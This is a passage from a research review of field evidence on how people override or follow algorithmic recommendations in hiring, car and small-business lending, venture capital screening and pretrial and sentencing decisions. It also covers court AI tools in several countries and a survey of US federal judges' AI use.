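The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have chosen faster workers who would leave sooner, but exceptions didn't noticeably raise output per hour in the companies that measured it.

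These managers had real control over hiring, and using more of it made the average result worse. Some of their exceptions may still have been right. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' own knowledge may be worth more in skilled jobs or in teams.

Bo Cowgill dealt with the missing outcomes more directly in a résumé-screening experiment, published as a working paper in 2020. An algorithm scored applicants for technical jobs, and the company interviewed a random selection of those it scored highly, including some whom human screeners would have rejected. Interviewers didn't know how each applicant had been selected. Applicants picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those picked only by people. Aka and colleagues note that the algorithm also raised interview rates for candidates from non-traditional backgrounds. The software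 overrode the human screeners' rejections, but people still conducted the interviews and made the offers.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked at a longer-term consequence of missing outcomes. An algorithm that learns only from past hires is most confident about the kinds of people the company already employs. If it always selects the safest candidates, it never learns about anyone else. They therefore gave applicants credit for uncertainty:

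score = estimated chance of success + a × uncertainty,

where a sets how much the company values learning. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 17% with an uncertainty of 6. A conventional algorithm prefers the first. With a = 1, the scores are 22 and 23, and the second gets the interview.

They tested the idea on past applications for professional jobs at a large US company. They estimated how rejected applicants would have done from the later results of borderline applicants whom lenient screeners let through but strict ones would have turned down. The exploring algorithm selected better and more diverse candidates than the company's screeners had. A conventional algorithm also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. No recruiter worked with either algorithm, so the study doesn't show how a reviewer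 would have changed the algorithms' choices.

### Do overrides make hiring worse or fairer?

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overrode a test more often made worse hires, while Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters chose a more even mix of men and women than the AI did. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different outcomes. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long hires stayed and how much they produced, not whether exceptions helped women or minorities. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance and had no data on job performance. A recruiter could improve that balance and still be worse than the software at predicting who will stay.

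There was no sign at Jobindex that a more even list required choosing weaker candidates, which would have made the findings harder to reconcile. Candidates responded positively slightly more often when the list was more even, but the correlation was only 0.07, and interest in a job is a poor measure of ability. Cowgill's experiment and *Hiring as Exploration* also suggest that a selection method can improve both quality and diversity.

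The jobs differed too. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study filled nearly identical jobs with the help of a test designed for those jobs, so their own judgment could add little. Jobindex's recruiters used a general matching tool to fill everything from nursing posts to board seats. A reviewer has more errors to correct when the tool fits the job poorly.

An employer could measure both effects by interviewing a random sample of the applicants on whom its software and its recruiters disagree. If it hired the people who passed, whether the software or the recruiters had favoured them, it could later compare their performance as well as the balance between groups. It would also learn which of the software's rejections its recruiters had been right to overturn, something an override rate alone can't show.

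## Field evidence from lending and investment

Like employers, lenders don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have done, so the best evidence again comes from randomly assigning applications to different procedures. One US car lender did this on a far larger scale than any of the hiring experiments.

### Car loans with and without an underwriter

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced software that could decide on loans without a person. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes how the company kept its human underwriters and gave each application an equal chance of going to them or to the software. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

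The software's loans had an average profit of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative difference of 6.8%, and interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. This counts against the view that people are most useful in difficult cases, although incentives explain some of the difference. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, such as $25,000 for a $20,000 car. Because lenders compete for each loan, underwriters had a reason to set a risky borrower's loan just under the limit and offer an attractive rate. Among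 loans just below the limit, the software's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. A lender might close some of that gap by changing what it rewards underwriters for.

Software that beats underwriters in ordinary times can do worse when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined US car loans from 2018 to 2022, before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Lenders that sell publicly traded securities backed by car loans must report whether software or a person underwrote each loan, which provides a rare public record of who made a decision. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, Nissan's finance company had people underwrite more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank had people underwrite all of them.

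Software usually decides the clear cases and leaves the rest to a credit analyst, who doesn't see everything the software's assessment is based on. A simple comparison of default rates would therefore make the software look better than it is. Khoei instead used credit-score cut-offs at Nissan and Volkswagen, above which software handled noticeably more of the loans. Borrowers just above and just below a cut-off should otherwise be similar.

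Before the pandemic, automated loans and underwriters' loans performed about equally well near these cut-offs. Khoei estimates that after it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely than underwriters' loans to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three. The second figure looks too large, since only 2.7% of all the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automation by only about 8.4 points. The estimation method in effect divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation, so a one-point jump in defaults would become an effect of about 12 points. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Fully automated lenders also did worse than mixed ones after the pandemic began, mainly on loans to people with low incomes or low credit scores.

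Underwriters seem to have become more cautious, making smaller and shorter loans. This fits the fact that the same reviewer can go from making decisions worse to improving them when the tool starts making more errors. But lenders can't hire and train underwriters in the week their model stops working. Lenders that used both models and underwriters moved only slightly more loans to underwriters during the pandemic.

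### Lenders who can change the model's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when a person sees a model's recommendation and can depart from it, which neither car-loan study shows. They studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, a form of lending in which business customers pay later. The suppliers had over 7,000 customers each on average, and all used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network scored customers from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit for each. In late 2018, the researchers gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit to reflect their own knowledge of the customer.

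Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The benefit came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. The extra discretion made no difference for private companies with such accounts, and it led to more late payments from customers that many suppliers competed over, perhaps because suppliers accepted more risk to win sales. Orders also rose 68% more in the slider group, but such a large effect is hard to explain when these suppliers didn't increase their total lending.

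Suppliers without the slider also used some discretion. Across the whole sample, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, so the experiment compared suppliers who had some discretion with suppliers who had more. Credit2B didn't save the slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Moving the slider changed the limit in the credit report that many suppliers needed for loan approval. Someone who read the report later might be unable to tell whether the limit came from the model or a person.

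*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI decided on every application from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, which left the AI less able to charge risky borrowers more, and it rejected so many applicants that the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer now receives the AI's report, meets the applicant online for about half an hour, and then decides. The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables, mainly with conventional machine learning, but it also uses LLMs "when applicable", according to the paper. There is hardly any other field evidence on LLMs in underwriting.

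The study covers about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. For 61% of them, the AI had recommended refusal, so the officers were clearly not rubber-stamping. They also changed the terms:

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Average term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Average profit per loan | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

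The officers' terms were more profitable than the AI's on 52% of loans, but some large losses pulled their average below the AI's.

These figures don't show whether the officers were right to overrule the refusals. The AI suggests an amount, rate and term even for applicants it would refuse, and the main estimate counts the profit on those terms as the AI's, although the company would have made no loan to those applicants if it had followed the AI's advice. The data also leave out refused applications, so they can't show how often officers turned down people the AI would have approved.

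Chen and colleagues give more detail on when officers help. Officers did better when their written comments contained information the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with interest payments. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday, when they might still have a weekly target to meet. Their decisions were also slightly worse in the half hour before dinner. Case complexity and officer fatigue together accounted for 38% of the statistical model's explanatory power, compared with 10% for the information in the comments.

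An override is therefore weak evidence of careful judgment. An officer who approves a loan against the AI's recommendation on Friday evening to reach a target may not have assessed the borrower. Better instructions may help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

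### Racial gaps in lending

Earlier research on mortgages gave mixed answers about whether automation narrows racial gaps. *Predictably Unequal?* (Andreas Fuster and colleagues, 2022) found that machine learning predicted defaults better than older statistical methods, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Robert Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky White borrowers. Online lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but similar gaps on those backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

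A model can also approve minority applicants less often without using race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found this pattern in the race-blind government systems that assess US mortgage applications. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets. Such differences explained most of the gap in lenders' refusal rates. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which reflected risks the researchers couldn't observe directly.

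In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used the Paycheck Protection Program to separate the effects of race and default risk. The program helped small US businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and set their terms, so lenders had no financial reason to worry about default. But many had far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first. The automation was software that took in applications and verified payrolls, not a model that predicted risk.

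Online lenders with highly automated systems made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks. Much of this difference was because automated lenders made smaller loans and reached places with few bank branches. Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of automation.

The first follows small banks that automated their processing during the program. Black-owned businesses had received 4.4% of these banks' loans, and automation raised their share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that didn't automate. After the researchers accounted for loan size, location and other characteristics, the increase was 4.3 points.

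The second uses about 280,000 applications submitted through Lendio, an online marketplace that distributed them among lenders almost at random. Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get a loan when Lendio sent their application to an online lender. When it sent the application to a conventional lender, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan there and 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from the program.

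Howell and colleagues also found that automation made more difference in places with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by sources such as Google searches and attitude tests. Together, these results are good evidence that people had been treating Black applicants worse and that automation reduced this. They don't show that a risk model would be fair, because in this program software replaced people in deciding whose paperwork to process first, a task where judging the borrower added little.

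### How venture funds find and rank companies

The average US venture capital firm considers about 200 companies and invests in four, according to earlier research cited in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025). Screening software can change which companies are among the 200. Crumling (2024) points out in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* that investors have traditionally found start-ups through people they know, whereas software can find any start-up with a digital presence. That could help founders who don't know any investors.

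Dozens of funds have built their own screening platforms, according to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025). Ronco and Barontini surveyed European venture capitalists for *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations* (2024) and found that AI use had risen markedly since 2022, and that screening was the most common use. AI reduced the time spent on due diligence (the checks before an investment), but the evidence of long-term benefits was inconclusive.

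Partners still decide which founders to back and on what terms, but they make few of the rejections. If software ranks 10,000 companies and the partners consider the top 200 and invest in four, they have rejected 196 companies, about 2% of all rejections.

### Investors' choices compared with a model's

A fund's own records rarely show what happened to the companies it ignored. Lyonnet and Stern avoided this problem by using French government data on 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010, most of which had no venture capital. They trained a model on three earlier groups of these companies, using over a hundred facts about each company and its founder that were available at the start, and tested it on the most recent group.

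The model's predictions often matched investors' choices. The median company with venture funding ranked higher than 83% of companies on the model's predicted chance of an exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing. But investors also backed companies that the model correctly predicted would do badly, and missed others that it correctly predicted would do well. Dropping the half of their investments with the worst predictions would have raised the average return multiple, the money received divided by the money invested, by an estimated 40%. Investing only in the 1% of companies with the best predictions would have nearly tripled it.

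These gains are probably overestimated. Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate what investors would have earned from companies they never funded, and don't know which of those companies wanted investors. When they considered only companies in the same industries and places as those with venture funding, the gain from choosing the best predictions fell to 50%. No fund used the model, so the study can't show whether partners would have followed its predictions.

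The usual worry about bias in these models is that training on past successes may lead them to favour familiar kinds of founder. In the French data, investors already favoured such founders. Founders who were men, lived in Paris or had attended elite schools succeeded more often, but investors gave these traits too much weight. Men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as their predicted success justified, founders in Paris twice as likely and elite-school graduates three times as likely. A model that weights these traits correctly could widen the range of founders a fund considers. A model trained to imitate the fund's earlier choices will reproduce the investors' exaggeration.

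*It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2022) compared an algorithm with 255 business angels, people who invest their own money in young companies. According to Luleå University of Technology (2020), the algorithm chose from 623 investment offers using the same kind of information the angels had, such as pitch materials and websites. Its picks returned an average of 7.3% a year, compared with 2.6% for the angels. Only highly experienced angels who kept their biases in check did better. The researchers reported in *Harvard Business Review* that the algorithm tended to pick White and male founders. A likely reason is that it learned from companies' survival, which depends partly on whether later investors fund them.

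Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, measured how closely each start-up's business description resembled those of earlier venture-funded companies in the same industry. Funds that adopted data technologies such as machine learning moved towards start-ups with familiar businesses. Among these, they became better at avoiding failures, but they also became less likely to back the rare start-ups that achieve major success, such as a stock market listing.

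Funds that adopt software may also differ from other funds in other ways. Bonelli therefore used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made it cheaper to start software and web companies. Funds that invested in those industries suddenly had more companies to assess and more reason to automate. The results suggest that the funds' software caused the change in their investments, although cheaper cloud computing may also have changed the kinds of start-up being founded.

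A venture capital fund can earn less by avoiding failures. Suppose a fund puts €1 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail, seven return €2 million each and one returns €40 million, for a total of €54 million. A more cautious fund has only six failures, but its other 14 companies return €2 million each, for a total of €28 million, about half as much.

Lyonnet and Stern's model predicted success near the top of the range, so historical data don't always lead to timid choices. Their data included companies that investors had ignored, and they looked for high revenue and exits rather than unusual ideas. Software can also favor familiar kinds of companies without favoring familiar kinds of founders. A fund's software might find a woman from outside Paris whom its partners would have missed, but favor her if her company resembles one that succeeded five years ago.

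### LLMs and professional investors

Researchers are starting to test LLMs inside funds' own screening processes. In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, for instance, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues ran an LLM agent on a venture capital database. Like the tests on anonymised founder profiles, such work doesn't show how a fund's partners respond to the software's selections.

There is better evidence that LLMs influence financial analysts, who forecast the earnings of listed companies. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and others of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The ban affected analysts' forecasts, which shows, without a survey, that some analysts had been relying on LLMs. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Sean Cao and colleagues, who built an AI analyst and found that adding human forecasts helped most with companies that were financially distressed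 or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands.

A person's involvement can also change how clients respond. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a large European savings bank in which customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, particularly for riskier investments, but not because they thought the advice was better. This gives a bank a commercial reason to mention a human reviewer even if the reviewer changes very little.

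### What refused borrowers and founders can find out

Borrowers who are refused credit often have a right to know why. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a refused consumer the main reasons or explain how to request them. Larger businesses and applicants for trade credit must request the reasons in writing. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive lets consumers ask for an explanation and human intervention if a lender uses automated processing to assess them. The EU's top court ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

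The stated reason for refusing a loan doesn't by itself reveal who decided. "Insufficient credit history" could be accurate whether software refused the loan, an underwriter agreed with the software, or an officer overrode a recommendation to approve. But the borrower knows that a lender refused her and can correct an error in her credit record or apply elsewhere. Refused applications also give regulators and researchers something to examine, as the Lendio data did.

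A founder usually has no right comparable to a refused borrower's. An investment in exchange for shares isn't credit, so the US rules on refused loans don't apply. In the EU, a founder may be able to request the personal data a fund holds about her, which could include a profile of her education and career, but she would first have to know which fund to ask. A 2023 California law requires venture capital firms to report demographic data on the founders they fund, but not on those they pass over. Lyonnet and Stern could study companies that French investors had ignored, but only because the national statistics office had surveyed new businesses for its own purposes.

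## Field evidence from courts

Researchers can measure a judge's part in a decision more precisely than a recruiter's or a loan officer's, because courts keep records of every case and often assign judges at random. In a few places, chance has also determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Researchers still can't observe what a defendant held in jail would have done if released.

### From past cases to points

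Statisticians build a pretrial risk score from the records of earlier defendants. They find which facts were linked to missed court dates or new arrests, then give each fact points based on the strength of the link. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the weights of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score with nine inputs, came from about 750,000 observations.

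An older Kentucky score adds up points from 12 yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) lists in *Who decides?*. Suppose the police arrest a man who has another case pending (7 points), a past failure to appear in court (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). His 13 points put him at the top of the moderate band. If court staff can't verify that he has enough to live on, he gets one more point and becomes high-risk. Judges saw only the band, so they couldn't tell whether a moderate-risk defendant had scored 6 or 13.

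The PSA printout gives the judge more information: the three scores, the nine facts behind them, the events in the person's criminal history that produced those facts, and a recommendation from the local table (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026).

### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of defendants were in these groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail. The law didn't change how the risk score worked, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction.

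Releases without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had not considered the risk bands until the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the bands in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without software.

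Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved. A recommendation to release lets the judge share responsibility for the visible mistake. The results fit this explanation, but they could also mean that judges simply accepted the legislature's policy. In either case, part of the decision had moved from the judge to the legislators who drew the line between 13 and 14.

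Elections provide more evidence that risks to judges themselves affect their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, in another American court system, judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

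### Judge, score or both

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from 2017 to 2019. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The PSA recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a person without a deposit.

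Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 76% of the time when they saw it and 70% of the time when they didn't. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A court that knew only the 76% figure could easily have mistaken judges' independent agreement with the PSA for rubber-stamping.

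To test accuracy, the researchers considered two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then didn't. They can't identify the first kind in any single case, but random assignment lets them compare totals between the two halves of the trial. Suppose 700 people in each half would have behaved well. If judges without the score gave signature bonds to 560 of them, and judges with the score gave them to 570, unnecessary bail orders fell from 140 to 130. The researchers can't observe the 700, but it should be about the same in both halves, so the difference of 10 doesn't depend on its exact value.

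The PSA score didn't significantly change judges' error rate for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. The PSA never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results it could have produced without a judge. It would have required bail from substantially more people who didn't need it than the judges did. For violent crime, judges were a better choice than the PSA alone as long as an unnecessary bail order counts at least about a third as much as wrongly releasing someone. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges, though it was given only the PSA's inputs and not the police account.

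The trial's final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of those who lost a signature bond got bail of $500 or less. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

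Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the PSA didn't distinguish well between risky and safe defendants in Dane County, and bail probably changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If bail makes so little difference, a judge can't achieve much by better predicting who should get it. Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores are generally weak in this way, because the scores predict what people will do if released but not whether bail would stop them.

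The same judges handled cases with and without the PSA. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, simulations with the Dane County cases suggest that this may have affected the results.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decided from files, without a hearing, and their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. The percentages below are calculated from the decisions that the two research teams report.

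| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Dane County: cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Utah: decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Utah: cash bail | 82% | 76% |

The score raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about six points in both places, though the starting levels were very different. In Utah, judges who saw a recommendation to release still required cash bail 72% of the time, compared with 80% in similar cases without the score. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on values, since Imai and colleagues found that decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail.

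### Judges with other goals

A judge may depart from a risk score because she cares about something it doesn't measure. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that the state wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% of prison-bound drug and property offenders out of prison, to offset longer sentences for violent crime.

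Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail, with people just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation affected sentencing, but fewer than half of those who received it avoided prison or jail.

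Overall, the score didn't reduce imprisonment for nonviolent crimes. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out. No robust evidence showed that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Age explains much of the gap between the recommendations and the sentences. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises their risk score, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Using the score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The judges may have predicted reoffending accurately and still been lenient with high-risk defendants because they were young.

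Racial disparities also appeared in how judges used their discretion. In Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) online appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, even after accounting for which judge decided. The score didn't measurably change racial gaps statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts that responded to it most.

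The score was also a weak predictor of reoffending. In a random pair of people, one who reoffended and one who didn't, the score ranks the reoffender higher 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more data reached only 59.1%. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences.

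Virginia introduced another score for sex offenders, which could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell. Avoiding blame may again be one reason, since a low score gave judges some protection if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

### Are overrides any good?

Bail offers a cleaner test of overrides than sentencing because the law gives the judge fewer goals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and a recommendation, along with facts the algorithm didn't use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness.

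Judges overrode 18% of recommendations. They rejected about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. The recommendations still influenced them, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

A strict judge will have fewer arrests among the people she releases because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how often the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested. The judge had detained some of those 80, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the results of more lenient judges, who received similar cases because the court assigned judges by shift.

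At the same release rate, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These figures depend on the estimates for detained people. If the analysis did not use the random assignment of judges, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. However, several other estimation methods gave similar results.

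The best judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and in similar cases, so their override rates wouldn't have identified them. They also had similar demographics, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. But they used facts outside the score differently. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

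The two studies tested different things, which may be why these results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where judges did better than the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions and therefore led to more unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness and tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. A score can rank people well even if its cut-off is badly chosen. The Dane County judges also held hearings, whereas the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had mostly decided before their hearings began.

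### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

Much of the public debate about these tools began with COMPAS, the commercial score that has many more inputs than the PSA and a secret formula. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who weren't arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of White people as medium or high risk. COMPAS's developer replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Mathematicians then showed that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses if the groups have different rearrest rates.

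In the same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on an appeal by Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had mentioned his high COMPAS score. The court held that judges may consider the score if it comes with written warnings about its limits, but they may not let it determine the sentence and must give independent reasons for their decision. Loomis's judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but some participants in the shortlisting experiment said much the same about recommendations that had changed their choices.

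### Court systems outside the United States

Estonia's "robot judge", the most famous example of a court system that goes further, doesn't exist. In 2019, *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one for claims of up to €7,000, and many articles repeated the story. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied it in 2022, saying there had been no such project or even an ambition to start one. The ministry was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, such as those for undisputed payment orders.

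**China.** Chinese courts have software that ranks, recommends and drafts. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when the law provides no clear rule. If a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judge must respond to it in the ruling. Other tools compare a judge's draft with the outcomes of similar cases and give a warning if it deviates too far. In Suzhou, the warning was also meant to help senior judges supervise their colleagues.

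It is unclear how free judges are to ignore these tools. In July 2022, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an article by the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing why they rejected its recommendation. The rules on similar cases are narrower. The court's December 2022 opinion bars AI from replacing judges however far the technology advances, limits its output to reference use, and allows judges to stop using it at any time. But if judges had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the AI, they would still have a reason to agree with it.

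Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues warned in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) that the data behind Chinese court software were incomplete, that the algorithms were often untested, and that such tools could weaken judges' authority. Newer systems use LLMs. In June 2024, Shenzhen's intermediate court introduced one that assists with 85 steps of a case, from filing to drafting the judgment. The Supreme People's Court presented a national legal model that November. A judge is supposed to review each draft and remains responsible for the ruling.

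**Malaysia.** Courts in the states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a sentencing tool in 2020, at first for drug possession and rape. It recommends a sentence based on earlier cases, but the judge can impose a different one. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, noted that the tool was trained on only about five years of local cases and that its developers removed race from the inputs. As in mortgage lending, leaving out race doesn't guarantee equal results.

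**Argentina.** Prometea drafts legal opinions for public prosecutors in the city of Buenos Aires, who submit them to the city's highest court. After a user answers a few questions, it finds the most relevant earlier rulings and fills in a text, mostly for repetitive disputes over matters such as housing benefits or taxi licences. A prosecutor reviews the draft and the court decides. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that judges had accepted the proposed solution in all 33 cases decided by then. As in Dane County, we can learn little from such a figure without knowing how often the judges would have reached the same result anyway. In repetitive cases, they probably would have done so very often.

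**Brazil.** The Supreme Federal Court's Victor system, developed from 2018, sorts appeals by legal theme so that staff can group cases that raise the same question. In December 2024, the court added MARIA, an LLM tool that drafts case summaries and reports. The Superior Court of Justice introduced Logos in February 2025 to analyse appeals and draft text for judges' offices. In March 2025, the National Council of Justice adopted a resolution that permits such drafting but requires human review and leaves the judge fully responsible.

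Private arbitration has moved closer to automated decisions. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The software assesses the claims and drafts the award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise before issuing.

There is little evidence of how any of these systems affect outcomes. Their operators mostly publish figures on speed and use. Prometea's developers, for example, reported that it could cut the work on 1,000 housing cases from 174 working days to 45. At eight hours a day, that is about 22 minutes per case, which might be enough to check a routine draft but not to study a difficult file. Unlike the trials in Wisconsin and Utah, none of the published figures come from comparing similar cases with and without the software, so readers can't use them to tell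 the judges' own decisions from those the software influenced.

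## What deciders and organisations report about their use of AI

Field studies cover only the few employers, lenders and courts whose records researchers could use. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from asking people about their use of AI or from disclosures that organisations are legally required to make. Both depend on what people know, what they are willing to admit and what they count as AI.

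### US federal judges

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the US federal courts, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). The researchers asked how often the judges used each of 12 listed products at work, from ChatGPT to the AI research tools in the legal database Westlaw, and, in a separate question, which tasks they used AI for.

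| What judges reported | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Had used at least one of the 12 products at work | 61.6% |
| Used one weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Used AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Used AI to review documents | 15.5% |
| Used AI to inform decisions | 4.5% |
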